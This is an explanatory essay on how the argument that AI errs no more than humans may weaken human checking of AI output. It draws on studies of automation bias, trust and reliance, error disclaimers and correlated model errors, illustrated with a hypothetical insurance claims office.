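# How treating AI mistakes as no worse than human mistakes can lead to overreliance on AI

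## The concern and the terms it needs

People who defend an AI system against complaints about its errors often reply that humans make mistakes too. This defence, the human comparison, holds that the system's errors are acceptable because people err as often, or as badly, at the same task. The reply is sometimes fair. The concern is that once it becomes common wisdom, people and organisations may check AI output less than they should, which researchers call overreliance. This concern draws on psychology, studies of automation in aviation and medicine, and the sociology of organisations, and the evidence for it is uneven.

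A hypothetical insurance office produces 10,000 claim summaries a month, each condensing a claimant's file for the person who decides on payment. Staff used to write the summaries and got 2% of them wrong, and the AI system that now writes them has the same error rate. When a claimant complains, the manager answers that people make mistakes too.

On error rates the manager is right. The error rate is the share of outputs that are wrong before anyone checks them, and the staff's old 2% is the human baseline, the measured human rate against which the office compares the AI. Both periods yield 200 wrong summaries a month. But claimants suffer only from the ones that get through. Suppose a checker reads every summary against the file and catches 80% of the wrong ones. That 80% is the detection rate, and the 40 wrong summaries that pass and that someone acts on are undetected errors. In general:

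undetected errors = number of outputs × error rate × (1 − detection rate)

Suppose the office then tells the checker to read only one summary in four, picked at random. If the checker reads these as carefully as before, the detection rate drops to 20% and 160 errors get through. The same happens if the checker skims every summary and catches a fifth of the errors. In both cases the harm quadruples, but the error rate and the truth of the manager's reply have not changed.

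### The five links

The suspected process has five links. Each could fail on its own, so each needs its own test.

| Link | What would support it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Public comparison: people widely repeat that AI errs no more than humans | The office's staff have heard the claim, believe it and think others accept it | Few have heard it, or most who have reject it |
| 2. Milder judgement of AI errors | People who have just read the comparison rate the same wrong summary as less serious than people who have not | The ratings do not differ, or the comparison makes them harsher |
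| 3. Looser organisational standard | The office tolerates more errors or demands fewer checks, and gives the comparison as a reason | The standard holds or tightens, or the office loosened it to save money before anyone made the comparison |
| 4. Less or poorer checking | Checkers open fewer files, or catch fewer errors that an auditor has planted | Checkers catch planted errors as often as before |
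| 5. More undetected errors | An independent audit finds more wrong summaries among those the office acted on | The audit finds no rise, perhaps because the AI improved enough to make up for weaker checks |

Some evidence links people's reliance on AI to their beliefs about how it compares with humans. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2021), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, recruited over 1,100 crowdworkers and found that such beliefs affect whether people heed AI advice. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports that participants in a lie-detection task who thought the average human was better than the AI departed further from its predictions (a rank correlation of 0.29). Both results concern beliefs about who performs better, and neither shows that people excuse an AI's errors because humans err too.

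The evidence so far mostly goes against the second link. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* describes a hospital whose staff accepted fewer errors from AI than from human readers. The algorithm had a 13% error rate in outside testing, against 10–14% for people doing the same kind of knee X-ray scoring, so the human comparison was available, but the staff did not apply it. Women interviewed in Sweden for *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* forgave a radiologist's missed cancer more readily than an AI's, reasoning that to err is human. This fits what psychologists call algorithm aversion, the tendency to judge an algorithm more harshly than a person, or avoid it more, after the same mistake. These studies don't establish whether hearing the human comparison softens that harsher judgement.

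The third link rests largely on historical analogy. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described how an organisation gradually redefines a departure from its standard as acceptable. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) applies her account to AI developers.

If the error rate stays the same, weaker checking almost necessarily leaves more errors undetected. *Check the box!*, an experimental study of AI tools that preselect job applicants, supports this link. It reports that how intensively people verified the tool's output influenced the quality of their decisions.

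Undetected errors also make the process hard to stop because they lower the measured error rate. If the office estimates the AI's error rate from the mistakes its checker catches, a fall in the detection rate from 80% to 20% looks like an improvement from 1.6% to 0.4%, and the manager would seem more justified than ever. People do rely less on an AI when they can see its errors. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 participants an AI tool that failed on one, three or five of ten diagrams, then let them bid for the chance to use it. Average bids were $0.27, $0.24 and $0.21 respectively. Without feedback, that correction disappears. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that participants who never learned the right answers found an assistant that had always been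 wrong as persuasive as one that had always been right.

### Trust, reliance and overreliance

People can rely on AI too much without trusting it too much. Lee and See draw the standard distinction in *Trust in automation*: "trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior". They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals under uncertainty and vulnerability. Beliefs about a system shape trust in it, and trust shapes the intention to rely on it, but workload, time and effort also affect whether someone acts on that intention. A checker in the claims office may distrust the AI but still approve its summaries without checking them because there are 10,000, while another may trust it and check anyway because the rules require it.

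Studies conflict on how closely trust in AI and checking its answers are related. Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, surveyed 153 frequent chatbot users, most of them students, and found no detectable link between general trust and double-checking (a correlation of 0.01, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to 0.17). *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports correlations of 0.50 to 0.78 between users' trust and their acceptance of wrong AI advice. Differences in method explain part of the gap. Pyae asked people about their habits, with only one question for trust and one for checking, and single-question measures are noisy. *Adjust for Trust* tracked actual decisions but grouped them by trust score before correlating, which averages out much of the variation between individuals and tends to raise correlations. Neither result justifies inferring how much someone checks from how much they say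 they trust.

Overreliance means accepting AI output, or handing a task to AI, more than its reliability warrants. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review, sets out a narrower definition used in many experiments, in which overreliance is accepting incorrect advice and underreliance is rejecting correct advice. This definition works well in a laboratory, where the experimenter knows every right answer. In the claims office, every undetected error would count as overreliance under this definition, even if the office already checked as thoroughly as made sense.

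How much checking does reliability warrant, then? As a rough rule, reading a summary is worth the trouble when

error rate × detection rate × loss from an undetected error > cost of the check

Suppose an undetected error costs £500, a check costs £4, and checks catch 80% of errors. If the AI makes errors in 2% of its summaries, each check saves £8 on average, so the office should check. If the error rate falls to 0.5%, each check saves £2, and the office can reasonably stop checking every summary. Neither calculation uses the staff's error rate. An AI that errs as often as the staff did therefore gives the office no reason to check less. At most, the equal error rates show that a check worth doing on the staff's summaries is still worth doing on the AI's, provided the AI's errors cost as much and are as easy to spot.

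Overreliance is harder to measure than to define. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) reviews the usual measures. The simplest is agreement, the share of cases in which the person's final answer matches the AI's, but it is the same whether the person deferred to the AI or had already reached that answer alone. "Switch fraction" is how often people abandon their first answer for the AI's. "Weight of advice" is how far they move toward the AI's answer. For example, someone who first values a claim at £1,000, sees the AI suggest £2,000 and settles on £1,500 has a weight of 0.5.

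All of these assume a separable piece of advice, and most assume a known right answer. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that these assumptions fail for language models, because their output may be partly right and their influence builds up over many turns of conversation. They propose looking at outcomes as well as outputs, and tracking how people verify text in which researchers have planted errors. Planted errors are the obvious choice for the claims office, since a checker could approve the 9,800 correct summaries with or without verifying them.

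Ibrahim and colleagues also had three language models label 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. The number of incidents involving overreliance grew between 2015 and 2025, and these incidents made up a sustained share of the total. AI deployment grew too, so the increase doesn't show that people check any given output less. The researchers acknowledge that empirical evidence on overreliance on language models is generally lacking, which they attribute partly to a lack of valid measures.

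### Automation bias and oversight norms

Checking can fail even when the checker intends to do it. Automation bias is the tendency to follow wrong advice from a machine, or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes a formal definition from Mosier and colleagues, which describes automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". In the office, a checker who approves a summary with the wrong date of injury, although the file shows the right one, makes an error of commission. A checker who overlooks a missing medical report because the AI did not flag it makes an error of omission. A related failure, automation complacency, occurs when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, according to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). A checker who also answers the phone is therefore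 at particular risk.

The effect can be very large. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The AI was simulated, with ten correct suggestions followed by 40 cases in which 12 suggestions were wrong, so the figures do not carry over directly to a real clinic.

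How much a checker is supposed to do depends on the oversight norm, a shared expectation of how much AI output should be checked, and by whom. A descriptive norm is what most people do. An injunctive norm is what others approve of, which in a workplace mainly means what those in charge approve of. *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) showed why this distinction is useful. The researchers left handbills on car windscreens in a hospital parking garage and watched what drivers did with them. 11% of drivers dropped the handbill on the ground when the garage was clean and 41% did when it was littered, although society disapproves of littering in both cases.

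The claims office could have the same split between rule and practice. Its written rule may require someone to read every summary, while everyone can see colleagues clicking "approve" after three seconds. The manager's reply to complaints affects the injunctive norm, because staff who overhear it learn which errors management will excuse.

Whether such signals change how people check AI output is a separate question. Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025), in *Would I regret being different?*, asked participants to imagine being a new analyst whose report had disappointed a client. Participants reported more regret if the analyst had consulted an AI tool than if the analyst had asked a senior colleague, and the difference shrank when AI use was the norm in the firm. So norms affected how people felt about having used AI, but the experiment did not measure checking, because participants had no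 AI output to check.

### What is not at issue

Relying on a system that is in fact better is not overreliance. If the AI got 1% of summaries wrong and the staff 2%, insisting on human authors would double the number of wrong summaries before any checking. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) notes that too little reliance can be as harmful as too much, though researchers have studied it less. It can also be more common. In a question-answering contest that *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) describes, human teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from AI help, while the AI misled them in 1.7% of the cases in which they had started with the right answer. The rate at which they were misled rose above 10% when two AI systems gave the same wrong answer.

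### Evidence on the whole process

No study appears to have traced how a public claim that AI errs no more than people affects an organisation's standard and, in turn, the number of undetected errors. Researchers have studied these steps separately, and have rarely studied even two adjacent steps together. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments on whether people doubt AI answers, verify them and rely on them. Of the 18 studies it tabulates, six examine verification, two examine doubt, and none examines all three. The review finds that researchers most often observe a change in reliance and assume that changes in doubt and verification led to it.

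*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) comes closest to testing this concern from start to finish. In the study, 175 students classified images of tissue samples with help from a simulated AI that was wrong on 10 of 60. One group first read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another that 80% were correct, and a third read nothing about accuracy. On the ten samples with bad advice, the groups erred 13%, 20% and 29% of the time, respectively. The difference between the two wordings, which matters most here, was not statistically significant. The only significant difference was between the first group and the uninformed one, and only on the later five of the ten samples. So a sentence about an AI's errors can change how many of them people accept. But neither sentence compared the AI with humans, and the study did not test whether an employer would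 loosen its standards.

Separate findings also cannot simply be added up. If the links form a simple chain, the effect of the first on the last is the product of the steps between them. Four steps of 0.5 each, on a scale where 1 is a perfect relationship, therefore give an overall effect of about 0.06. A direct test would need many real claims offices, some where managers compare AI mistakes with human mistakes and some where they do not. Researchers would plant errors in both groups and count how many get through.

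## Public claims that AI errs no more than people do

Well-known figures in the technology industry have given the claims manager's reply in public, often when asked about an AI system's failures, but they mean different things by it. Some mean that AI errs less often than people. Others mean that it is unfair to hold AI to a stricter standard than a person, or that some harm from AI is acceptable if total harm falls. A claimant might agree that the AI gets fewer summaries wrong than the staff did, yet deny that this excuses the error that cost her a payout.

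Such statements show that the human comparison is in circulation. How many people believe it is a matter for surveys.

### Claims that AI errs less often

In May 2025, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, was asked about its models at the company's developer event. "I suspect that AI models probably hallucinate less than humans," he replied, according to Business Today's *Anthropic CEO says AI hallucinates less than humans now* (2025), which cited TechCrunch. To hallucinate here means to state something false with confidence. Amodei first said that the comparison depends on how one measures it, and he added that the models "hallucinate in more surprising ways". The headline stated his suspicion as fact and then mentioned "a catch".

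The catch in Amodei's full remark is a reason to check AI output differently from human work, and perhaps more. A claims checker who knows that tired colleagues swap digits in dates will look at the dates, but her experience with colleagues gives her no reason to look for a physiotherapist's report that the AI invented. The security researcher Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders have similarly argued that AI mistakes differ in kind from human ones.

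In a lawsuit that music publishers brought against Anthropic, the publishers' lawyer said that an Anthropic witness had cited an academic report that did not exist. The judge saw "a world of a difference" between a missed citation and an AI hallucination, Fortune (2025) reported. Anthropic's attorney then explained that her team had found an article and asked Claude, the company's AI model, to format the citation. She called the result "an honest citation mistake and not a fabrication of authority", in effect asking the court to treat it as an ordinary human error.

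Amodei gave no figures with his remark. Supporting a claim about error rates requires giving people and the AI the same task, counting errors by the same rule, and testing enough cases to tell the two rates apart. Researchers have made mistakes in such comparisons before, often in how they measured human performance.

In 2016 Xiong and colleagues at Microsoft announced "human parity" in speech recognition. They had professional transcribers write down recorded telephone calls. The transcribers got 5.9% of the words wrong on calls between strangers discussing a set topic and 11.3% wrong on casual calls between friends and relatives. Microsoft's system got 5.8% and 11.0% wrong. The next year an IBM team commissioned its own transcriptions of the same calls and measured human error at 5.1% and 6.8%. By IBM's figures, Microsoft's system had not reached parity on either set and was well short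 of it on the calls between friends and relatives.

Microsoft announced parity again in 2018, for translating Chinese news into English. Hassan and colleagues defined parity to mean that raters' scores for machine and human translations did not differ by a statistically significant amount. Their raters scored one sentence at a time. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) then asked professional translators to compare the system's output with human translations. The translators showed no significant preference on accuracy when they judged isolated sentences, but they clearly preferred the human versions of whole documents. Some errors, such as translating one name in two ways, are noticeable only when sentences are read together. Toral and colleagues (2018) also found that part of the Chinese test material had itself been translated from English, which made it easier for the machine, and that parity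 disappeared on text originally written in Chinese. Translation systems have improved greatly since then, so these findings are weak evidence of today's error rates, but they show that a test can miss the errors that matter most to a reader.

Robotaxis are a better-documented case. Waymo, the largest American operator, publishes its crash rates beside human benchmarks for similar streets. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reports the company's claim of a 95% reduction in serious crashes. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that an independent study also found fewer crashes.

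Waymo has also used the human comparison to defend its car's conduct in a single collision. On 23 January 2026, one of its cars hit a child in Santa Monica who had suddenly entered the road from behind a tall SUV. Waymo wrote in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact and that, according to its own model, "a fully attentive human driver" would have hit the child at about 14 mph. One collision cannot establish a collision rate, and the 14 mph figure depends on the model's accuracy. The model also seems to use the car's approach speed for the human driver, although a careful driver might have gone slower near a school.

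Despite the comparison, the federal road safety regulator investigated the collision after Waymo contacted it on the day of the collision, as Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026) reported. Regulators have also demanded evidence for comparisons in advertising. Blanchard and colleagues cite DoNotPay, a company that marketed its chatbot as the equivalent of a human lawyer without substantiating the claim. The US Federal Trade Commission's final order of January 2025 included a $193,000 penalty.

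Some executives go further than saying that AI errs no more than people do. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told CNBC that AI was "no longer hallucinating". The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang claims AI no longer hallucinates, apparently hallucinating himself* points out that this is false, though Huang may have meant only that errors had become much rarer. The article adds that if AI had become reliable, most human review would be unnecessary. The comparison with people does not support that conclusion, because anyone who makes it accepts that AI errs.

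### Claims that people judge AI unfairly

The technology writer Daniel Miessler (2025) answers common complaints about AI in *Stop Judging AI Using Standards You Don't Apply to Humans*. Critics say that AI gives different answers to the same question. Miessler replies that 100 security experts would also disagree about how to assess a system, and that one expert who repeated the assessment over several months would disagree with himself. Critics also call AI output trash. He argues that much of what both humans and AI produce is garbage and some is spectacular, and he cites phone customer service and low-budget films as examples of bad human work.

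Miessler mainly objects to treating a silly mistake as evidence of low intelligence. He argues that a model that can't count the b's in "blueberry" may still be clever, just as Einstein was clever even though, by Miessler's account, he could barely dress himself. This is a reasonable point about ability, but it has no direct bearing on how much people should check a model's output.

A claim that AI is judged unfairly must show that people judge it more harshly than they judge humans, and that no relevant difference justifies this. The hospital staff who accepted fewer errors from AI than from human readers support the first point. Miessler's examples are weakest on the second, because several of them, such as listing one's favourite restaurants, are tasks that nobody checks. Organisations often check a person's work when a mistake would be serious. If the claims office reads every summary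 by a new clerk for six months, treating the AI equally means reading its summaries too.

Varun Oberoi (2026), in *Why AI should read every number twice*, describes one possibly relevant difference between AI and human mistakes. Oberoi, who co-founded a technology company, writes about AI that extracts data from handwritten logs, lab certificates and scanned forms. A model may read a crossed 7 as a 1 or turn milligrams into micrograms. "People make them too," he says of such mistakes. But he worries that the model returns a wrong value as confidently as a right one, and that asking how sure it is doesn't reliably show which values to doubt. Teams then either check every value, which uses up most of the time they hoped to save, or check none. Oberoi accepts the comparison with people and still argues for more checking.

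In April 2026 the writer and investor Om Malik complained of a double standard in terms close to Miessler's. He wrote that "we forgive human error as if it were weather" while treating machine error as heresy. He had been reading about several recent technology failures officially attributed to human error. In one, Anthropic accidentally released 512,000 lines of its internal code. Malik argued that people know how people fail, through tiredness, copying mistakes or stolen passwords, and have familiar rituals for explaining it, such as the incident report, but that they have nothing comparable for AI.

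Courtney Nash of the Resilience in Software Foundation and John Allspaw, a former chief technology officer of Etsy, told Malik he was wrong. Both specialize in resilience engineering, the study of how complex systems fail and recover. In *What's wrong in my thinking about Errors?*, Malik (2026) sets out the objection as he understood it from Nash. She argued that people don't forgive human error. They use the phrase "human error" to close an investigation, usually by making a scapegoat of whoever was at the controls, and the faults in the system stay hidden. Malik wrote that resilience engineers see the category as "a stop-sign meant to end inquiry".

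A reader who had investigated mining accidents commented that in his work it was "utterly unacceptable" to conclude that a worker was hurt because they put an arm in a machine. Investigators had to find out whether the guard was missing, damaged, or made the job so difficult that workers took it off. Nash agreed with him. Malik accepted much of the criticism but said his original premise still felt real to him.

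Both sides offer arguments and experience but no measurements, and they may be describing different people. The Swedish women who forgave a radiologist for missing a cancer were judging as patients, while an employer who writes "human error" in a report may well punish the person named in it.

If Nash is right, though, the claims manager's reply is worse than an excuse, because saying that people make mistakes too applies to AI a phrase that already stops organisations from asking why things go wrong. He could have asked which kinds of file the AI misreads, and whether the checker had time to open them. No experiment has yet shown that the phrase has this effect when managers apply it to AI.

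### Claims that some harm is acceptable

At TechCrunch Disrupt, a technology conference in San Francisco, an interviewer asked Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, in October 2025 to suppose that robotaxis had reduced road deaths overall but that a Waymo car was involved in a fatal crash. The interviewer asked whether society would accept a death that a robot might have caused. "I think that society will," she said, according to The Independent's *Waymo co-CEO says society will accept a death*, which relays a report by SFGate.

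She was predicting how people would react, not arguing that they should accept the death. She said the challenge was to make sure that society sets "a high enough bar on safety" for companies. Waymo publishes its crashes in an online hub, and she urged competitors to do the same. In her view, a company that is not transparent is not doing what it must to "earn the right to make the roads safer". She said that Waymo slows down and resets "all the time", and had once stopped to deal with cars that were blocking emergency vehicles. The company talks about when a fatal crash will happen, not whether, and plans for it. "We really worry as a company about those days," she added, in a remark that Futurism also took from SFGate.

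Both outlets led with the prediction. A reader who saw only the headlines would have learned that Waymo expects society to accept a death, but nothing about the safety bar or the published data. Whether readers remember the claim without its conditions is untested, but a qualified statement could plausibly become common wisdom this way, without its qualifications.

The prediction and the moral claim need different evidence. Testing the prediction requires observing how the public and regulators respond to an actual death. The moral claim requires showing that total harm falls, which a lower rate doesn't guarantee. If robotaxis halve deaths per mile but cheap rides triple the miles people travel by car, deaths rise by half. The moral claim also requires an argument that a lower total justifies harm to people who would otherwise have been safe, and crash statistics can't establish that.

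Deaths are also so rare that measuring their rate takes a long time. If a fleet drives *n* miles without a death, one can be 95% confident that its true death rate is below about 3/*n* per mile. American roads see a little over one death per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need roughly 250 million miles without a death to show that it does no worse. In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in self-driving car safety, estimated that Waymo would need about 20 years without a death at its deployment rate at the time. He called the company's statements that it was already saving lives "hype". A larger fleet would cover the distance sooner, and data on injuries accumulate much faster than data on deaths.

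The claims office shows how someone can be right that AI errs no more often than people but wrong that it does no more harm overall. Suppose the AI improves until it gets 1% of summaries wrong, half the staff's old rate, so there are 100 wrong summaries a month instead of 200. If the office then stops checking because the AI is better than people, all 100 get through, compared with 40 when staff wrote the summaries and someone checked them.

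Even if total harm had fallen, the office would still have to explain why it allowed harm that an easy check could have prevented. The trade-off justifies only the harm that remains after worthwhile precautions. Mawakana's conditions allow for this, since outsiders can use published crash data to see what further precautions a company could take. Mawakana, Amodei and Miessler did not tell anyone to check AI less in these statements, so anyone who draws that conclusion is going beyond what they said.

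### Notices that AI can make mistakes

Users of AI products see disclaimers far more often than they read interviews. OpenAI's notice below ChatGPT's text box has long read "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." OpenAI admits here that ChatGPT errs, without comparing it with people, and leaves the checking to users. It doesn't tell them how often ChatGPT is wrong or which answers to doubt.

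Such notices seem to do little. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which medical students used ChatGPT to help them reach diagnoses, some with the standard warning and others without it. According to Blanchard and colleagues, who review the trial, the warning did not change how the students took the AI's advice. The trial measured only that outcome, so it does not show whether students ignored the warning or tried to check the advice and failed.

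A more explicit instruction to check AI advice had a mixed effect. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), Bo, Wan and Anderson tested three interventions among 400 people working on logic problems and numerical estimates. One added a sentence to every piece of AI advice that began "Remember to verify this information". Another highlighted the words the model was least certain about, and the third gave advice that implied the answer without stating it. Each intervention reduced overreliance in at least some settings. But participants generally got no better at telling good advice from bad, and in some conditions they grew more confident after making the wrong choice about whether to rely on the AI. The researchers also doubted that an unchanging disclaimer would stay effective over long use.

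A disclaimer might raise trust if users read it as a sign of honesty. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, showed 52 people short passages of advice with and without disclaimers. One respondent said the disclaimer increased their confidence because it made the AI seem aware of its limitations. The ratings do not show that this reaction is common. Participants rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 out of 5 even for passages that had none, and the highest-scoring placement received 3.40, a difference that was not statistically significant.

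A user can agree that AI makes mistakes and still believe a particular falsehood it produces. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Spearing and colleagues in which a warning about AI as a source lowered people's general trust in it but did not reduce the influence of specific AI-generated misinformation. Companies that post notices about AI mistakes also advertise the same products as reliable, which may cancel any doubt the notices create.

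None of these experiments tested whether reading for years that AI can make mistakes leads people to regard its errors as normal, but they do suggest that the content of a notice matters. Blanchard and colleagues report that descriptions of where a particular AI tends to fail helped people detect its errors in three kinds of task. The claims checker, knowing from a notice that the AI often leaves out medical reports from before the accident, would at least know which pages to open.

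## When an error-rate comparison with people is fair

An equal error rate means equal harm only if everything else that determines harm is equal too. Multiplying the number of undetected errors by their average severity, the average cost of an error that gets past the checker, gives the expected harm:

expected harm = number of outputs × error rate × (1 − detection rate) × average severity

Suppose AI summaries are so cheap that the claims office takes over the work of two other branches. It now produces 30,000 summaries a month, and its checker, who has three times as much to read, catches 60% of the wrong ones instead of 80%.

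| | Staff write the summaries | AI writes the summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries per month | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Error rate | 2% | 2% |
| Detection rate | 80% | 60% |
| Undetected errors | 40 | 240 |
| Cost at £500 each | £20,000 | £120,000 |

The harm is six times as large, although the error rates are identical. To keep undetected errors at 40 at this volume, the AI would need an error rate of about 0.33%, a sixth of the staff's. Even that assumes checkers still catch 60% of errors, and they may catch a smaller share as errors become rarer.

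Whether the extra 20,000 summaries should count against the AI depends on what they replaced. If staff at the other branches used to write them, with the same error rate and the same careful check, people were already letting 120 errors through across the three branches, so the AI doubles the harm instead of multiplying it by six. If nobody summarised those claims before, the AI's errors should be compared with the mistakes decision-makers made when they worked from the full files.

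Severity is easy to misjudge because checkers catch some kinds of error more often than others. Suppose 180 of the 200 wrong summaries in the original office contain a date slip that costs £50 to fix, and 20 leave out a medical report, at £4,550 each. The average is £500. If the checker catches 160 of the date slips but none of the omissions, because a summary with a missing report looks normal, the detection rate is still 80% and 40 errors still get through. But those errors cost £92,000 instead of the £20,000 expected from the average. An AI whose worst errors look plausible can therefore do far more harm than clerks with the same error and detection rates.

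### Correlated errors

The formula gives an average, and errors can be distributed very differently in two arrangements with the same average. Fifty clerks will rarely all misread the same new hospital form, but a single model that misreads it is likely to do so in every file where it appears. Errors that tend to occur together are called correlated errors.

For *n* decisions with error rate *p*, where ρ is the correlation between the errors in any two of them:

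variance of the number of errors = n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

With 1,000 decisions and a 2% error rate, the expected number of errors is 20, however correlated the errors are. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation is about 4.4, so most batches contain between 11 and 29 errors. If the correlation is 0.1, the standard deviation is about 44. Since a batch can't have fewer than zero errors, a spread that wide means many good batches and a few terrible ones. For example, five batches in six might have no errors and one in six about 120.

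This makes an AI's error rate hard to measure. In that example, an office that tested the AI on one batch would find no errors five times out of six. If the errors have a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 outputs provide about as much evidence about the long-run error rate as ten independent ones. The bad batches may also do more harm than the average error rate suggests, because an office that can correct 20 wrong payouts in a month may not be able to correct 120.

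Correlated errors have one advantage, provided someone notices the first one. Once the office knows that the AI misreads the form, it can search for every file that contains it and fix the problem once. It can't do this with unrelated errors because they have no common feature to search for.

People's errors are correlated too. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) describes a 1986 experiment with 27 independently developed versions of one computer program. Across a million tests, the versions failed together much more often than chance predicted, as one would expect if some inputs are harder than others. The claims clerks also share training and templates, so a comparison with the AI shouldn't assume their errors are uncorrelated.

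Correlation also weakens an obvious remedy, which is to have a second AI do the same work and look into every disagreement. Two readers with the same error rate are both wrong in this share of cases:

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If two models each have a 2% error rate and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 4 of 10,000 summaries. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong on 102, so the second model misses about half of the first model's 200 errors. This calculation assumes that no one detects an error when both models are wrong, so it overstates the number of undetected errors if the models make different mistakes in the same summary and still disagree.

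A correlation of 0.5 is plausible. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 15 current models and measured average correlations of 0.46 on a mix of easier benchmarks and 0.38 on a harder one, or 0.53 and 0.40 for models from the same family. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models both missed a multiple-choice question on one leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed more often in their errors, even when they came from different companies.

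Code may be different, because *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. But repeated attempts by the same model were still strongly correlated, so asking one model twice is a weak check even for code.

Adding more models doesn't remove the overlap in their errors. Chen gave 67 models a set of 330 mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%. Calculations from the correlations between pairs of models had predicted about 2%. The exact ratio between the observed and predicted rates is uncertain because there were only 17 such problems, but voting among the models could not have produced the right answer to any of them.

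### Safeguards built for human mistakes

A human checker may do better than a second model if people err on different cases from AI. But Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* that existing safeguards suit the mistakes people typically make, which differ from AI's. For example, casinos rotate their dealers because people make mistakes when they do one task for too long. Hospital staff write on the correct limb before surgery and count the instruments afterwards.

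Such measures work because human mistakes are fairly predictable. People err at the edges of their knowledge, and someone who makes one calculus mistake will probably make others. People also make more mistakes when they are tired or distracted, and they often admit that they don't know. Schneier and Sanders argue that language models' mistakes are spread much more evenly across topics, and that models state wrong answers as confidently as correct ones. In their example, a model might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to propose that cabbages eat goats.

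If they are right, the same checking routine will catch a smaller share of AI errors than of human ones. The claims office may read new clerks' work closely, double-check anything written late on a Friday, and accept summaries with little checking from a clerk who has been reliable for ten years, but none of these habits would help it find the AI's mistakes.

Their January 2025 essay relies on examples rather than measurements. Later evidence supports its point about confidence. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models on 1,042 questions. Models whose written answers scored higher for relevance tended to score lower for correctness (a rank correlation of −0.46), and only about half of the legal norms the models cited were the right ones. The essay's point about scatter fits these results less well, because reliability varied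 systematically from one area of law to another. A law firm could use that pattern to decide which answers to check first.

Schneier and Sanders concede that some AI failings resemble human ones. Small changes in wording can change a model's answer, just as they change people's answers to pollsters. Some models also seem to lose track in the middle of long documents. Later studies have found further similarities. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that changing a single word in an everyday reasoning problem could raise or lower the accuracy of both people and models. In *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025) gave older open models 3,202 multiple-choice questions that students had also answered. When the models were wrong, they picked the students' most common wrong answer about 50–59% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance.

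The most detailed comparison separates the kind of mistake from the case in which it occurs. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) analyses puzzle answers from over 1,700 people and two language models, one of them at three levels of reasoning effort. In each puzzle, the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. The researchers searched for a short program that would produce each wrong answer, and found one for about half of them.

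The programs for human and machine errors both tended to be simpler than the correct rule, and both often fitted only some of the examples. In one puzzle, the rule was to colour the rarest shape red. Many people coloured the rightmost shape red instead, which fitted the first two examples but not the third. Using the wrong feature like this was the most common error for both people (45% of the errors that the programs reproduced) and the models (43–64%).

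But people and models often failed on different puzzles. Across 400 puzzles, the rank correlation between human and model success rates was only 0.30–0.34, compared with 0.49–0.82 between the model set-ups. Three of the four set-ups used the same model, which probably raises the second range. Even so, AI errors in this test resembled human errors much more in type than in which puzzles they occurred on.

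When a person checks an AI's work, which cases each gets wrong matters more than what kinds of mistakes they make. The checker can catch a kind of mistake that she also makes, as long as she doesn't make it on the same case. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, individual physicians named the correct diagnosis in 30–38% of the cases in which a language model had left it out. This is not a detection rate, because the physicians were diagnosing the cases themselves rather than checking the model's answers. But most of the models in the study outperformed the average physician, so the result does show that less accurate people can still correct a more accurate model.

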